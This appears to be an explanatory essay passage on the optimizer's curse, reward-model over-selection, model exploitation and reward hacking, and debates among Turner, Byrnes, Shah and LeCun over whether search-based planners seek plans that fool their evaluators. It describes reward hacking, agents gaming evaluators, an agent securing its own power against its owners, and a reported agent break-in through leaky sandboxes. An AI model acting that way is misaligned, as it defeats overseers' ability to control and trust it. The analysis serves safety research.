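If the plans differ in quality, the winner has earned part of its high score. Suppose true values vary around a mean m with a standard deviation of 3, and independent errors have a standard deviation of 4. Variances add, so the scores have a variance of 9 + 16 = 25 and a standard deviation of 5. The share of the variance that is real is h = 9/25, or 0.36. If values and errors are both normal, the expected true value of a plan with score S is

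m + h(S − m)

On average, 36% of any plan's lead over the mean is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* describes this with the breeder's equation. When a farmer breeds from the tallest plants, the next generation gets only the heritable part of the parents' extra height. The table gives averages for the winning plan, measured from the mean.

| Number of plans | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best plan available |
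| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 9.7 |

Adding candidates inflates the winner's score more, but it also makes the winner better, so the curse is a reason to distrust the score rather than to search less. The inflation also shrinks as the true values move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some miscalculated figures from a simulation of this effect, but the pattern remained.

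Shrinking every score by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking. But when the model predicts some plans better than others, the less reliable scores should shrink more, and this can change the ranking. Suppose the plans' true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Plan A scores 6, with an error whose standard deviation is 1, so its true value is on average 90% of its score, or 5.4. Plan B scores 10, but its error has a standard deviation of 4, so its true value is on average only 3.6. A planner that compares raw scores picks B. A wide search makes such cases more likely, because it compares familiar plans with unfamiliar ones that the model predicts badly, and these produce more of the extreme scores.

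Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods of this kind, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The adjustment requires a rough estimate of the size of the error in each score, which is often unavailable when the planner uses a learned model.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If the errors are normally distributed, a higher score is always a better sign. This is no longer true if the errors have *heavy tails*, which means that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Beyond some point, a high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent plan.

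Suppose the plans' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model scores 999 plans in 1,000 exactly right. The remaining plan hits a glitch, such as the simulated robot passing through a wall, that adds a huge random bonus to its score. A plan with a glitch always ranks above any plan without one, but its true value is about 0 on average.

| Number of plans | Chance that a glitch wins | Winner's average true value |
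| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

Here more search leads to worse decisions. Searching ten thousand candidates gives no better result than picking a plan at random. A test on a few hundred random plans might not reveal the problem, since most such tests would contain no glitch.

Choosing the best-ranked option can also pick out a model's errors when there is no randomness. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model has unlimited, noiseless data from every setting of a control, yet none of the predicted gain is real. To see how this can happen, suppose a robot's payoff rises in proportion to its speed up to 90% of full speed, where it reaches 100, and then falls steeply to zero at full speed. A straight line through the origin fits most of this range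 well, but it is highest at full speed, where it predicts a payoff of 95 and the robot earns nothing. The model's average error is modest because little of the data lies near full speed, but the optimizer always chooses full speed.

### Measurements with learned scorers

Some of the best measurements of over-selection come from language models. In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model writes N answers, a second network called a *reward model* scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Unlike most rollouts, these answers can be easy to check afterwards.

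Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat this as a race between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If μ_c is higher, correct answers do better in a typical comparison, so a second sample helps. But the highest of n scores lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above its mean, so for large n the group with the wider spread wins. If wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The two leaders draw level at about

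n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Suppose correct answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The turning point comes after about 7 samples if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 3,000 if it is 1.25. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out how common correct answers are. If correct answers have the wider spread, accuracy eventually rises towards 100% with more samples, even if correct answers score lower on average and accuracy falls at first. Heavy tails are therefore harmless, and even useful, when the correct answers have them.

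Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from school mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Accuracy rose quickly with the number of samples when a perfect judge chose the answer, but it often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell when a real reward model chose. Correct answers had higher average scores, but for most of the six reward models the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the highest-scoring answer in a large sample could still be wrong.

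They also tested a rule that estimates the turning point from the scores alone and stops sampling there. With the reward model that suffered most from over-selection, the rule raised accuracy on the affected problems and saved computation, but it did not raise accuracy on the others. The rule assumes that the higher-scoring group of answers is the correct one, which can't be verified from the scores alone.

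A scorer trained on more data can usefully choose among more candidates, but the improvement is slow. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of answers. They trained much smaller scorers on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgments about which of two answers was better. Each scorer then picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the largest true gain it reached at any number of answers.

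That gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of judgments. √(ln M) rises by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest scorer, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

Their theory explains why both data and selection matter. The true gain can't exceed

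σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is here the spread of true quality, p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K a measure of how hard the system selects. For best-of-N, K is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 for 100 answers and 8.0 for 8,192. Once K passes the second term, the scorer has no information left with which to tell the top answers apart, and further selection can only follow its errors. Aouad and colleagues recount that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found the same rise in 2023, followed by a decline, in a similar experiment with a large reward model standing in for human judges. They could not find a clean law for how the amount of data changed it.

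### When the model reverses an order

The optimizer's curse concerns the winner's score, which can be far too high even when the planner has picked the right plan. *Model exploitation* concerns the choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines it through pairs of policies. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in reality and J′(π) its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

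J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

For example, the delivery robot's long route is worth 6 both in reality and in the dry-weather model, but the short route is worth −1 in reality and 8.9 in the model.

The paper's main theorem covers policies that choose each action with some probability. A set of these policies contains an *open set* if it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. On any such set, an imperfect model reverses the order of at least one pair of policies unless it ranks every pair exactly as reality does, or every policy has the same return, either in the model or in reality. So if a model gives the same return to some policies whose real returns differ, but not to all policies, it must also reverse at least one pair.

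The proof compares the slopes of the true and predicted returns, meaning how each return changes when a policy's probabilities change slightly. Unless the two slopes point in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the slopes point in the same direction throughout the open set, the two rankings must agree everywhere, because the returns are ratios of polynomials in the probabilities.

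Suppose a robot picks the better option in two unrelated choices with probabilities p and q. Its true return is 2p + q, but the model undervalues the first choice and predicts p + q. Raising p by 0.02 and lowering q by 0.03 increases the true return by 0.01 but reduces the predicted return by 0.01, so the model is exploitable. A planner that uses the model will still set both p and q to 1, which gives the highest true return.

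The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that the planner will choose the worse policy in such a pair, and the loss may be tiny if it does. Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, since the theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best.

The theorem also doesn't cover finite sets, such as the 1,000 action sequences a planner might draw. Some finite sets are safe. The paper gives an example with three policies for a task with two states, each with one rewarded action. One policy always picks the rewarded action, another never does, and the third does so in only one state. Their order is the same under every model of how actions change the state, however wrong. In other finite sets, such as the robot's two routes, a model can easily reverse the order. The paper leaves open which conditions make a finite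 set safe.

### The link with reward hacking

In *reward hacking*, the environment is right but the reward function is wrong. Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in 2022 by the same kind of reversal, using two reward functions instead of two models, and proved a similar theorem for open sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* recovers their result as a special case.

We can restate any case of model exploitation as reward hacking. In such a case, the model reverses the ranking of two policies, π and π′, where π is better under the true reward. For each policy, we count how often it takes each action in each state in the real environment, giving later visits less weight. We then define a false reward for each state and action as the count for π′ minus the count for π. Under this reward, π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences between the counts, which is always positive.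 The false reward therefore ranks the two policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

Some errors in the reward can't be reproduced by an error about where actions lead. Suppose the true reward is 1 for pressing a red button and the false reward is 1 for pressing a blue one, whatever the state. The two rewards rank "always red" and "always blue" in opposite orders. No error about where the buttons lead can produce this reversal, because the return doesn't depend on the state.

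Skalse and colleagues' second theorem, whose original statement lacked one minor condition, shows that for almost any finite set of policies, some imperfect reward function never reverses the true ranking of any two. No such guarantee holds for models, because the return is a weighted sum of the rewards but depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way, and probabilities can't be negative.

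### A safe horizon

Small reversals matter little, so the paper also asks when a model can't reverse an order by a wide margin. Call a reversal larger than e if

J(π) − J(π′) > e and J′(π′) − J′(π) > e

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

[J(π) − J′(π)] + [J′(π′) − J(π′)] > 2e

Each bracket is the model's error in predicting one policy's return. If the model is never off by more than e for any policy, the left-hand side is at most 2e, and the reversal is impossible.

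For rewards between 0 and 1, the simulation lemma limits these errors to h(h − 1)d / (1 + (h − 1)d), where d is the largest one-step error and h the effective horizon. Setting this equal to e and solving for h gives the *safe horizon*:

H = ½ [1 + e + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)]

For e = 1, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/√d steps, where d is the one-step error. An error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101.

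| One-step error d | e = 0.1 | e = 1 | e = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 37 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 322 |

To plan ten times as far ahead, the agent needs a model about 100 times more accurate. We can't improve on the formula without knowing more about the errors. For example, an agent might choose between two buttons that both earn 1 per step. The first is safe, but each press of the second has a 1% chance of permanently ending all rewards, and the model mistakes each button for the other. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the safe button is worth 11 and always pressing the risky one is worth 10, so the model prefers the button that is worse by 1. At a horizon of 101, the values are 101 and 50.5, so the gap grows to 50.5.

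The guarantee rules out reversals in which both margins exceed e, but the agent can lose more than e, up to 2e, if the model prefers the wrong policy by a small margin. In points, the tolerance also grows with the range of the rewards. For the delivery robot, which can earn 10 or lose 100, a tolerance of e = 1 means 110 points. Its model is wrong by 0.09 per step, so even with a horizon of four steps, the theorem rules out only reversals in which both margins exceed 110 points. It does not rule out the reversal that puts the robot on the wet floor, which has margins of 7 and 2.9.

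### How much do planners exploit their models in practice?

The best-known example comes from *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They recorded a random player in a version of the video game Doom, where the aim is to survive as long as possible while monsters throw fireballs. They trained a model on these recordings, then evolved a small controller entirely inside the model's simulation of the game. In some early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

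The researchers could vary how random the dream was. In the least random one, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 time steps out of 2,100. In the real game it lasted 193, slightly less than a player making random moves, who lasted 210. In a more random dream, the controller lasted only 918 steps, but it lasted 1,092 in the real game.

Exploitation explains only part of the gap between 2,086 and 193. In the least random dream, the monsters hardly fired whatever the controller did, so every controller scored well and the search could not distinguish good controllers from bad ones. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because the controller had found particular movements that work only in the model.

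Two studies from 2026 found less of a problem. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns for their gradient-based planner, *Dream-MPC*, on one task, swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that the short prediction horizon and constant replanning limit errors.

This is limited evidence because the planner started from a trained policy, considered five candidates and took one gradient step on each, so it had little chance to exploit the model's errors. In the version built on Dreamer, the agent also scored only 147 out of 1,000 on this task, and a model has less opportunity to overstate returns when there is little reward to predict. In a separate test on three tasks, including the pendulum, taking more gradient steps or planning further ahead sometimes lowered the real return. Spieler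 and Behnke think an inaccurate model may be the cause, especially when the planner looks further ahead than the model did in training.

Younger (2026) tested the concern more directly in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards, using a model trained on a fixed set of recordings. *Successive convexification* replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current plan, solves the simpler problem, and repeats this up to 40 times. Because it follows the model's slopes closely, it might find the model's errors faster than random sampling does. Younger compared it with two random-sampling methods, MPPI and the cross-entropy method, which in the main tests drew 65,536 candidates in each of six rounds.

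Every planner overestimated the return of its plans. The average overestimate ranged from 2.05 to 2.19 points across planners with ten-step plans, and from 2.41 to 2.56 with thirty-step plans. These errors are large, since whole episodes usually earned between 0.5 and 2.5 points. When successive convexification started from a plan that MPPI had found, it overestimated return no more than sampling did. Without that start, it overestimated the least of all the planners at ten steps and the most at twenty and thirty.

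Much of the excess probably comes from how the terminal value was trained, not from selection. Younger trained it to estimate how well the better actions in the data turn out, so its estimates are higher than what the planner achieves. If this adds about 2 to every score, the ranking doesn't change.

The safety predictions were also reliable. Whenever a planner kept some distance from the hazards, at least 93% of its collisions came shortly after a plan that the model had predicted to be unsafe. Successive convexification with the sampled start had only 12 collisions without such a prediction in 720 episodes. This suggests that planners were not mainly exploiting false predictions of safety, because most collisions would then have followed plans predicted to be safe.

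However, all the planners Younger compares pick high-scoring plans from the same model, so they might all exploit its mistakes to the same degree, and the comparison would miss this. A better test is whether more search leads to a lower real return. We can check this because Younger also ran both sampling planners with only 512 candidates per round. The table gives average returns on the first of two tasks, which has fewer hazards. For plans of 20 and 30 steps, the last column is calculated from the differences Younger reports between planners.

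| Plan length | Planner | 512 candidates per round | 65,536 to 120,000 per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | MPPI | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 10 steps | Cross-entropy method | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 20 steps | MPPI | 2.07 | 1.69 |
| 20 steps | Cross-entropy method | 2.58 | 1.41 |
| 30 steps | MPPI | 1.59 | 1.13 |
| 30 steps | Cross-entropy method | 1.22 | 1.28 |

Using more than a hundred times as many candidates clearly improved the return in only one row and lowered it in four. The largest fall, from 2.58 to 1.41, is consistent with over-selection. But each figure for the longer plans comes from 30 episodes with one trained model, so much of the pattern could be due to chance. On the second task, which Younger tested only with ten-step plans, the extra candidates raised the return from 0.39 to 0.51 for MPPI and from 0.38 to 0.49 for the cross-entropy method.

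Several differences could explain why the Doom controller found such blatant tricks and the later planners apparently didn't. The controller ran in the dream for up to 2,100 steps without any input from the real game, while the planners stayed much closer to the safe horizon, looking 10 to 30 steps ahead and then observing the result. Ha and Schmidhuber also let the controller read the model's internal state, which made it easier to learn what the model would do next. Their data came from random play, so a skilled controller soon reached situations missing from the model's training data. Dream-MPC's agent gathered new data as it learned, so its model could correct errors in the places the planner visited. Younger's model couldn't do this, but its terminal value was trained only on actions that appear in the recordings.

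The studies also measured different things. If the planner chooses a trick that works only in the model, it has ranked the plans wrongly. A gap between predicted and actual return doesn't necessarily show this, because the model may overestimate every plan by a similar amount. To tell which is happening, a researcher would have to carry out some of the rejected plans and check whether their scores were as inflated as the winner's.

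## Does such a planner look for plans that fool its own ranking?

Even a planner with a perfect model has to judge the futures it predicts. Suppose a machine is supposed to make diamonds, and its model predicts the result of every plan down to the last atom. Some procedure still has to score each predicted future. If that procedure scores cubic zirconia, a cheap imitation, as diamond, then plans for making cubic zirconia will rank highly even though every prediction was correct. Chess programs avoid this problem for finished games because the rules define checkmate exactly. The problem arises when a person, a formula or a neural network has to judge something that nobody has defined exactly.

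In 2022, Alex Turner argued that some planners will actively search for mistakes of this kind. Turner works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. He wrote the first essay on this argument with Garrett Baker, and several other researchers disputed the argument in long online exchanges.

### Turner's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent searches all possible plans for the one with the highest evaluation.
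2. Some plans get a high evaluation by misleading the evaluator, without achieving the goal.
3. A wide enough search finds these plans and ranks them above the honest ones.
4. Nobody can build an evaluator that withstands an unlimited search.

If all four hold, the agent carries out a plan that only looks good to the evaluator.

Even an excellent evaluator can go wrong, as Turner illustrates by imagining people with enhanced abilities who study a plan for 5,000 years before estimating how many diamonds it will yield. There would still be some long plan that impairs their minds as they study it and makes them report a huge number. One commenter proposed that the evaluators spend the first 4,999 years becoming better judges and return an error message if in doubt. Turner replied that the search would still find a plan that fools them unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust.

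A wide search favours misleading plans because their scores have no natural ceiling. If the best honest plan yields a million diamonds, it scores about a million, but an erroneous score can be any number. Capping the scores would let the best honest plans tie with the misleading ones, but Turner expects many misleading plans to reach the cap too. If 99 misleading plans reached it for every honest one, an agent that broke ties at random would choose an honest plan 1% of the time.

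Although checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, Turner denies that this helps an evaluator when the inventor is trying to get past that particular evaluator's check. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates with no calculation behind them.

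The argument is about errors in how the agent evaluates plans, not about physical tampering, such as a robot seizing the computer that stores its score. One critic thought Turner had confused the two. Turner answered that the evaluator in question is applied to plans inside the agent, so its errors take effect while the agent is still planning.

### Wanting diamonds or wanting a high estimate

Turner distinguishes an agent that wants diamonds from one that wants a high estimate of diamonds. He gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, the boy comes to care about these things himself. In the other, he cares only about how his mother would rate his plans, which he predicts using a mental model of her.

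At first, the boy who wants high ratings from his mother and the boy who values hard work both study. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unwittingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve him, so the boy who wants ratings starts spending time near the gym. Much later, when he is far more intelligent, he discovers that scribbling strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes his model of her return a rating of 10 million, whereas good behaviour gets 8 or 9. The boy who values hard work has no reason to do this, because it involves no hard work.

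An agent can use ratings to choose a plan without making high ratings its goal. For example, someone might think of five ways to spend the day with a brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. They are using an evaluator, but their aim is to have fun. If their aim were instead to choose the plan that *seemed* most fun, they would gladly accept one that sounded wonderful only because they had misjudged it. Turner added this clarification in December 2022, after many readers had taken the argument as an attack on all planning.

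He concludes that the difficulty comes from the design rather than from alignment as such. One reason is that a secure evaluator seems as hard to build for a simple goal, such as diamonds, as for a complicated one, such as human values. If the goals caused the difficulty, the simple one should be easier. This is suggestive, but the shared difficulty could also arise because both goals have to be judged in the open world, where any evaluator will encounter situations that nobody foresaw.

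Most planners that sample and rank rollouts resemble neither boy. The cross-entropy method has no representation of its evaluator. It moves towards the plans with the lowest cost, so it treats a misleading plan with a low cost the same as a good one. Turner separately criticizes the ideal form of this design, an exhaustive search that returns the top plan. Such a planner doesn't specifically look for plans that fool its evaluator, but a wide enough search returns one anyway.

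### Agents with values of their own

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, doubted that any capable agent could do without an evaluator. People choose plans that feel like good ideas, so something in the brain must be rating them. Byrnes later distinguished agents that do whatever their evaluator rates highly, which includes nearly anything that plans, from agents whose goal is the high rating itself, like a person who thinks only about how to feel good. Turner found nothing to disagree with in this, so he objects to agents whose goal is a high rating and to exhaustive search, not to evaluators in general.

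Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the more difficult objection that instilling the agent's values can also go wrong. If the designers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them, the agent may come to value pictures of diamonds. Or it may come to value pretty, transparent rocks and eventually cover the universe with quartz. In both cases the designers don't get diamonds, even though the agent hasn't fooled any evaluator.

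Shah also described an agent that sincerely values diamonds and finds a cheaper way to make them that leaves some impurities. It runs so many factories that a saving of 0.001% is worth a lot, so it has a reason to work out how impure a diamond can be and still count as one. Its search for efficiency also tests the limits of its own concept of a diamond.

Turner replied that an agent with values treats an overrated plan as a mistake to avoid, while an agent that wants ratings treats it as a success. He also thinks values needn't be perfect, because they are many separate influences on decisions and losing one (a habit of adjusting plans to get a few more diamonds, say) does little harm. Shah accepted this for missing values but not for wrong ones, because an agent with a wrong value uses all its intelligence to pursue the wrong thing. Byrnes similarly argued that if the agent's idea of a diamond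 differs from the designer's, the agent will see a clever new method in what the designer considers a loophole.

Shah was also more optimistic about evaluators, arguing that an evaluator has to withstand only the plans its agent can find. It could examine the reasoning behind a plan and how the agent was trained, and reject any plan that would make the agent smarter without improving the evaluator. Turner still disagreed.

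Turner's distinction matters most for an agent that can think about its own evaluator, because such an agent can treat a suspiciously high rating as either a warning or an opportunity. But the distinction doesn't show that instilling good values is easier than building a good evaluator. That would require comparing how far each attempt is likely to fall short, and neither side had measurements.

### How much selection does a real search apply?

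Real planners examine only a tiny share of the possible plans, and Turner says he seldom considers more than three. Bits measure the strength of a search, and each bit halves the set of candidates. Picking the best of N random plans applies log₂ N bits, so picking the best of 10,000 applies about 13.3. A plan made of 50 numbers with ten settings each has 10⁵⁰ possible versions, and singling out one takes 166 bits.

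Suppose one random plan in a billion would mislead the evaluator. Finding one takes about 30 bits of selection, and a planner that draws 10,000 plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing one. But a robot that makes 20 decisions per second, each from 10,000 fresh random plans, would draw such a plan about 17 times a day.

Searching in rounds also applies more selection than the number of rollouts suggests. Drawing 9,000 plans at once and keeping the best applies about 13 bits of selection. If the planner instead runs 30 rounds of 300 plans and keeps the best tenth each time, each round can add 3.3 bits, for a total of up to about 100. The real total is lower because late rounds change little and refitting the Gaussians loses information.

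The effect of selection also depends on where the candidates come from. One commenter gave the example of a network that generates pictures of faces. If you generate 10,000 pictures and keep the five that a face classifier scores highest, they will probably all be faces, although a search over every possible image would find meaningless patterns with higher scores. Another participant suggested that, as a rule of thumb, it is safe to apply slightly fewer bits of selection than it takes to make the generator produce a misleading image, but nobody knows that number in advance.

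Shah pointed out that considering only two or three plans does not by itself protect against plans that fool the ranking, because some earlier process has already selected those plans. In TD-MPC2, for example, some candidates come from a policy that has learned to favour actions the critic overrates. Much of the selection therefore happens during training, before planning starts.

Yano and colleagues found that thirteen bits can also be enough to reveal a weak reward model's errors, even though the answers came from ordinary sampling and not from a search for those errors. The small size of real searches is therefore some reassurance only if the evaluator's errors are rare among the candidates.

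### Would giving up the top plan be a handicap?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, worried that a developer whose system doesn't always take the top-ranked plan would lose to an otherwise evenly matched developer whose system does. A safe design that performs worse may then be of little use, because others will build the more effective one.

Turner thought this was backwards, because an agent that searches everything has to spend effort protecting its evaluator from its own search. It would do better to leave large parts of the plan space unexplored. A commenter added that a reflective agent would foresee that exhaustive search would select a misleading plan, and would drop the method in its own interest.

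Dai answered that such an agent still picks the top plan from the part it does explore. People search narrowly and still fall for scams, cults and strange ideologies, some of which began as honest attempts to answer hard questions. An AI system as capable as a society might need to search as much as one, and so run into as many dangerous ideas. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for misleading ideas and raised his estimate of how common they are, but maintained that an agent that tries to avoid such ideas is much safer than one that seeks them out. Another critic objected that anyone who knew which parts of the plan space to avoid would already be halfway to solving alignment.

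A softer selection rule doesn't necessarily help. One commenter expected practical systems to choose at random with better-looking plans more likely, much as MPPI weights its rollouts. Dai replied that if one option scores vastly higher than the rest, this rule chooses it almost every time too. With exponential weights, a plan that scores 10 temperature units above its rivals gets about 22,000 times the weight of each, so it wins 69% of the draws even against 10,000 of them. (Quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of plans, limit this effect but give up some performance.)

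A planner can sometimes pass over its top-ranked option without losing anything. Tree-search programs do this whenever they play the most visited move instead of one with a better average result. But this protects only against lucky results, because the search also visits a move more if the evaluator consistently overrates it.

### LeCun's case for fixed objectives

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and later founded the company AMI Labs, regards planning in a world model as the way to make AI controllable. LeCun calls the design *objective-driven AI*. The slides of LeCun (2023) divide it into modules:

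- Perception estimates the state of the world.
- The world model predicts future states.
- The cost module computes "discomfort" from a state.
- The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost.
- A short-term memory stores past states and their costs.
- A configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun split the cost into an *intrinsic cost*, which engineers hard-wire and no training can change, and a *critic*, which learns to anticipate future costs. The planner then looks for the plan that minimizes

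C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ) + V(sₙ)

where C is the intrinsic cost of a predicted state, including any guardrails, and V is the critic's estimate of the costs after the horizon. This is the usual score with its sign reversed. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun again describes planning as specifying a target state and using optimization to find the interventions that lead to it. V-JEPA 2-AC's robot-arm planner is a simple example, with a photograph as the target.

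LeCun argues that planners can be made safer than language models. Developers correct language models by fine-tuning them on examples, but people can ask an endless variety of questions, and the training never covers them all. In his view, a guardrail in a planner's cost function applies in every situation, including new ones, because the planner chooses each action by minimizing that function. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls such systems "controllable and safe by design, not by fine-tuning". Crest Africa reported that in 2025 he proposed hard-wiring AI systems to act only towards the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails", with simple rules such as not running people over.

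A hand-written cost is useful because an engineer can read it, test it separately and change it without retraining the world model. But the planner minimizes the cost it computes from predicted states, so a guardrail against hitting people works only if something recognizes people in those states.

Suppose a delivery robot considers 10,000 plans, of which 500 save time by passing dangerously close to someone. If the recognizer has an independent 0.1% chance of missing each dangerous plan, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. That plan then ranks first if it is faster than all the safe ones. If all 500 plans pass the same person in nearly the same way, the recognizer will tend to miss all or none of them, and the chance is closer to 0.1%. Both figures are the same whether or not the rule is hard-wired.

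### Byrnes's criticism

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that LeCun's paper leaves out the difficult part, deciding what goes in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's suggestions include hunger, pain, curiosity, and pleasure in human company and in other people's joy.

The simple drives can bring the agent into conflict with its owners. An agent penalized for low battery charge may predict that people might not always recharge it, and so try to secure its own power supply. One penalized for boredom may seek control over what it does. Byrnes thinks removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because an agent with almost any goal has reasons to stay switched on and gain resources, and because curiosity may be necessary for learning.

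Social drives need a way of measuring things like joy. Since LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to do this, Byrnes tries the obvious method:

1. Record video from the robot's cameras.
2. Have people rate each frame on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?"
3. Train a network to predict the ratings.
4. Freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

An agent with this cost might strap people to beds and keep them on heroin, so that they thank it endlessly. The frames would show happy people praising the robot. Byrnes says that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect otherwise, but doesn't claim that this would certainly happen.

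The more technical objection is that two learned components have to judge situations unlike their training data. The frozen network has to rate scenes that nobody labelled, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans that nobody has tried. The search makes both problems worse because it looks for the plan with the lowest estimated cost. Byrnes imagines an agent that likes watching films of happy people. While editing its own films, it finds that certain textures make them wonderful to watch, and so discovers an input that fools its frozen network. Byrnes had defended evaluators against Turner but agrees that a learned one can fail in this way under a strong search.

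A reader objected that the cost module in LeCun's design works on the model's latent states, not on raw images. Byrnes replied that the two problems would remain and that people would find latent states harder to label. A frozen module's input representation would also keep changing as the world model learns. A number in a latent state that indicates "person nearby" today might indicate something else after further training. Another commenter proposed slowing the world model's learning until people can keep up, perhaps so much that it hardly changes within five years. Such a slow model would lose much of the adaptability that makes a learned model attractive. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) describes the commenter's further modifications.

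### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) tested guardrails that judge another system's proposals in a simulated driving task. With a guardrail trained on the long-term consequences of actions, 77% of runs succeeded and 19% failed, compared with 40% and 59% for GPT-5 set to think as little as possible. With a guardrail that had privileged information, 85% succeeded and 13% failed. Training the guardrail for the task therefore helped greatly, which supports LeCun's view that engineering can make guardrails much better. But the results don't show how the trained guardrail would perform against a planner that searched thousands of plans for one it would wrongly accept.

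*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm and blocks an action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Because an agent might find convoluted interpretations that get around a general safety rule, the paper proposes that the guardrail also raise a warning if harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of the rule. This should make loopholes rarer, but it would also block more harmless actions.

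The planning experiments described earlier give mixed evidence. Younger's planners were not mainly finding plans that only looked safe, but they worked in a small world with clearly defined hazards. Over-selection was worse with learned reward models, on problems where wrong answers can closely resemble right ones. Neither setting is nearly as open as the world Turner and Byrnes have in mind, and neither involves an agent that understands its evaluator.

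Byrnes was still critical in July 2026. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Byrnes (2026) names AMI Labs among the efforts that choose actions by reinforcement learning or search without a known way to make the result care about people. A hand-written objective will have loopholes, and the input that maximizes a learned objective tends to be bizarre, like the images that score highest on an image classifier. Penalizing unfamiliar plans would help, but it would also block the original ideas that people want from the system, so Byrnes expects developers to keep lowering the penalty. He accepts that engineers can patch loopholes one by one while an agent is confined to a game. He also thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains plan and search and people are often kind.

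LeCun continues to treat safety as ordinary engineering. Digital Watch's session summary, *Steering the future of AI*, reports that he compared AI to aircraft, which careful design and regulation have made safe. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blames poor oversight and system design for recent incidents such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and calls these incidents "totally preventable". He says that the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

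Those agents were built on language models, so the incidents don't test LeCun's design directly. But if LeCun is right that the agents only did what people had asked, the incidents are also examples of what Byrnes fears, an agent pursuing its given objective in a way its designers failed to rule out. LeCun expects engineers to close such gaps as they do in aircraft, but Byrnes replies that an aircraft doesn't search for the gaps its engineers missed.

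## What happens when the world contains the planner and others who predict it?

Most planning methods treat the planner as separate from the world it simulates. A delivery robot's model contains roads and wet floors, but not the computer that does the planning, and nobody in the simulated street tries to predict the robot's next move. The theory of ideal planning starts from the same assumption. Its central agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

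### AIXI, the ideal planner

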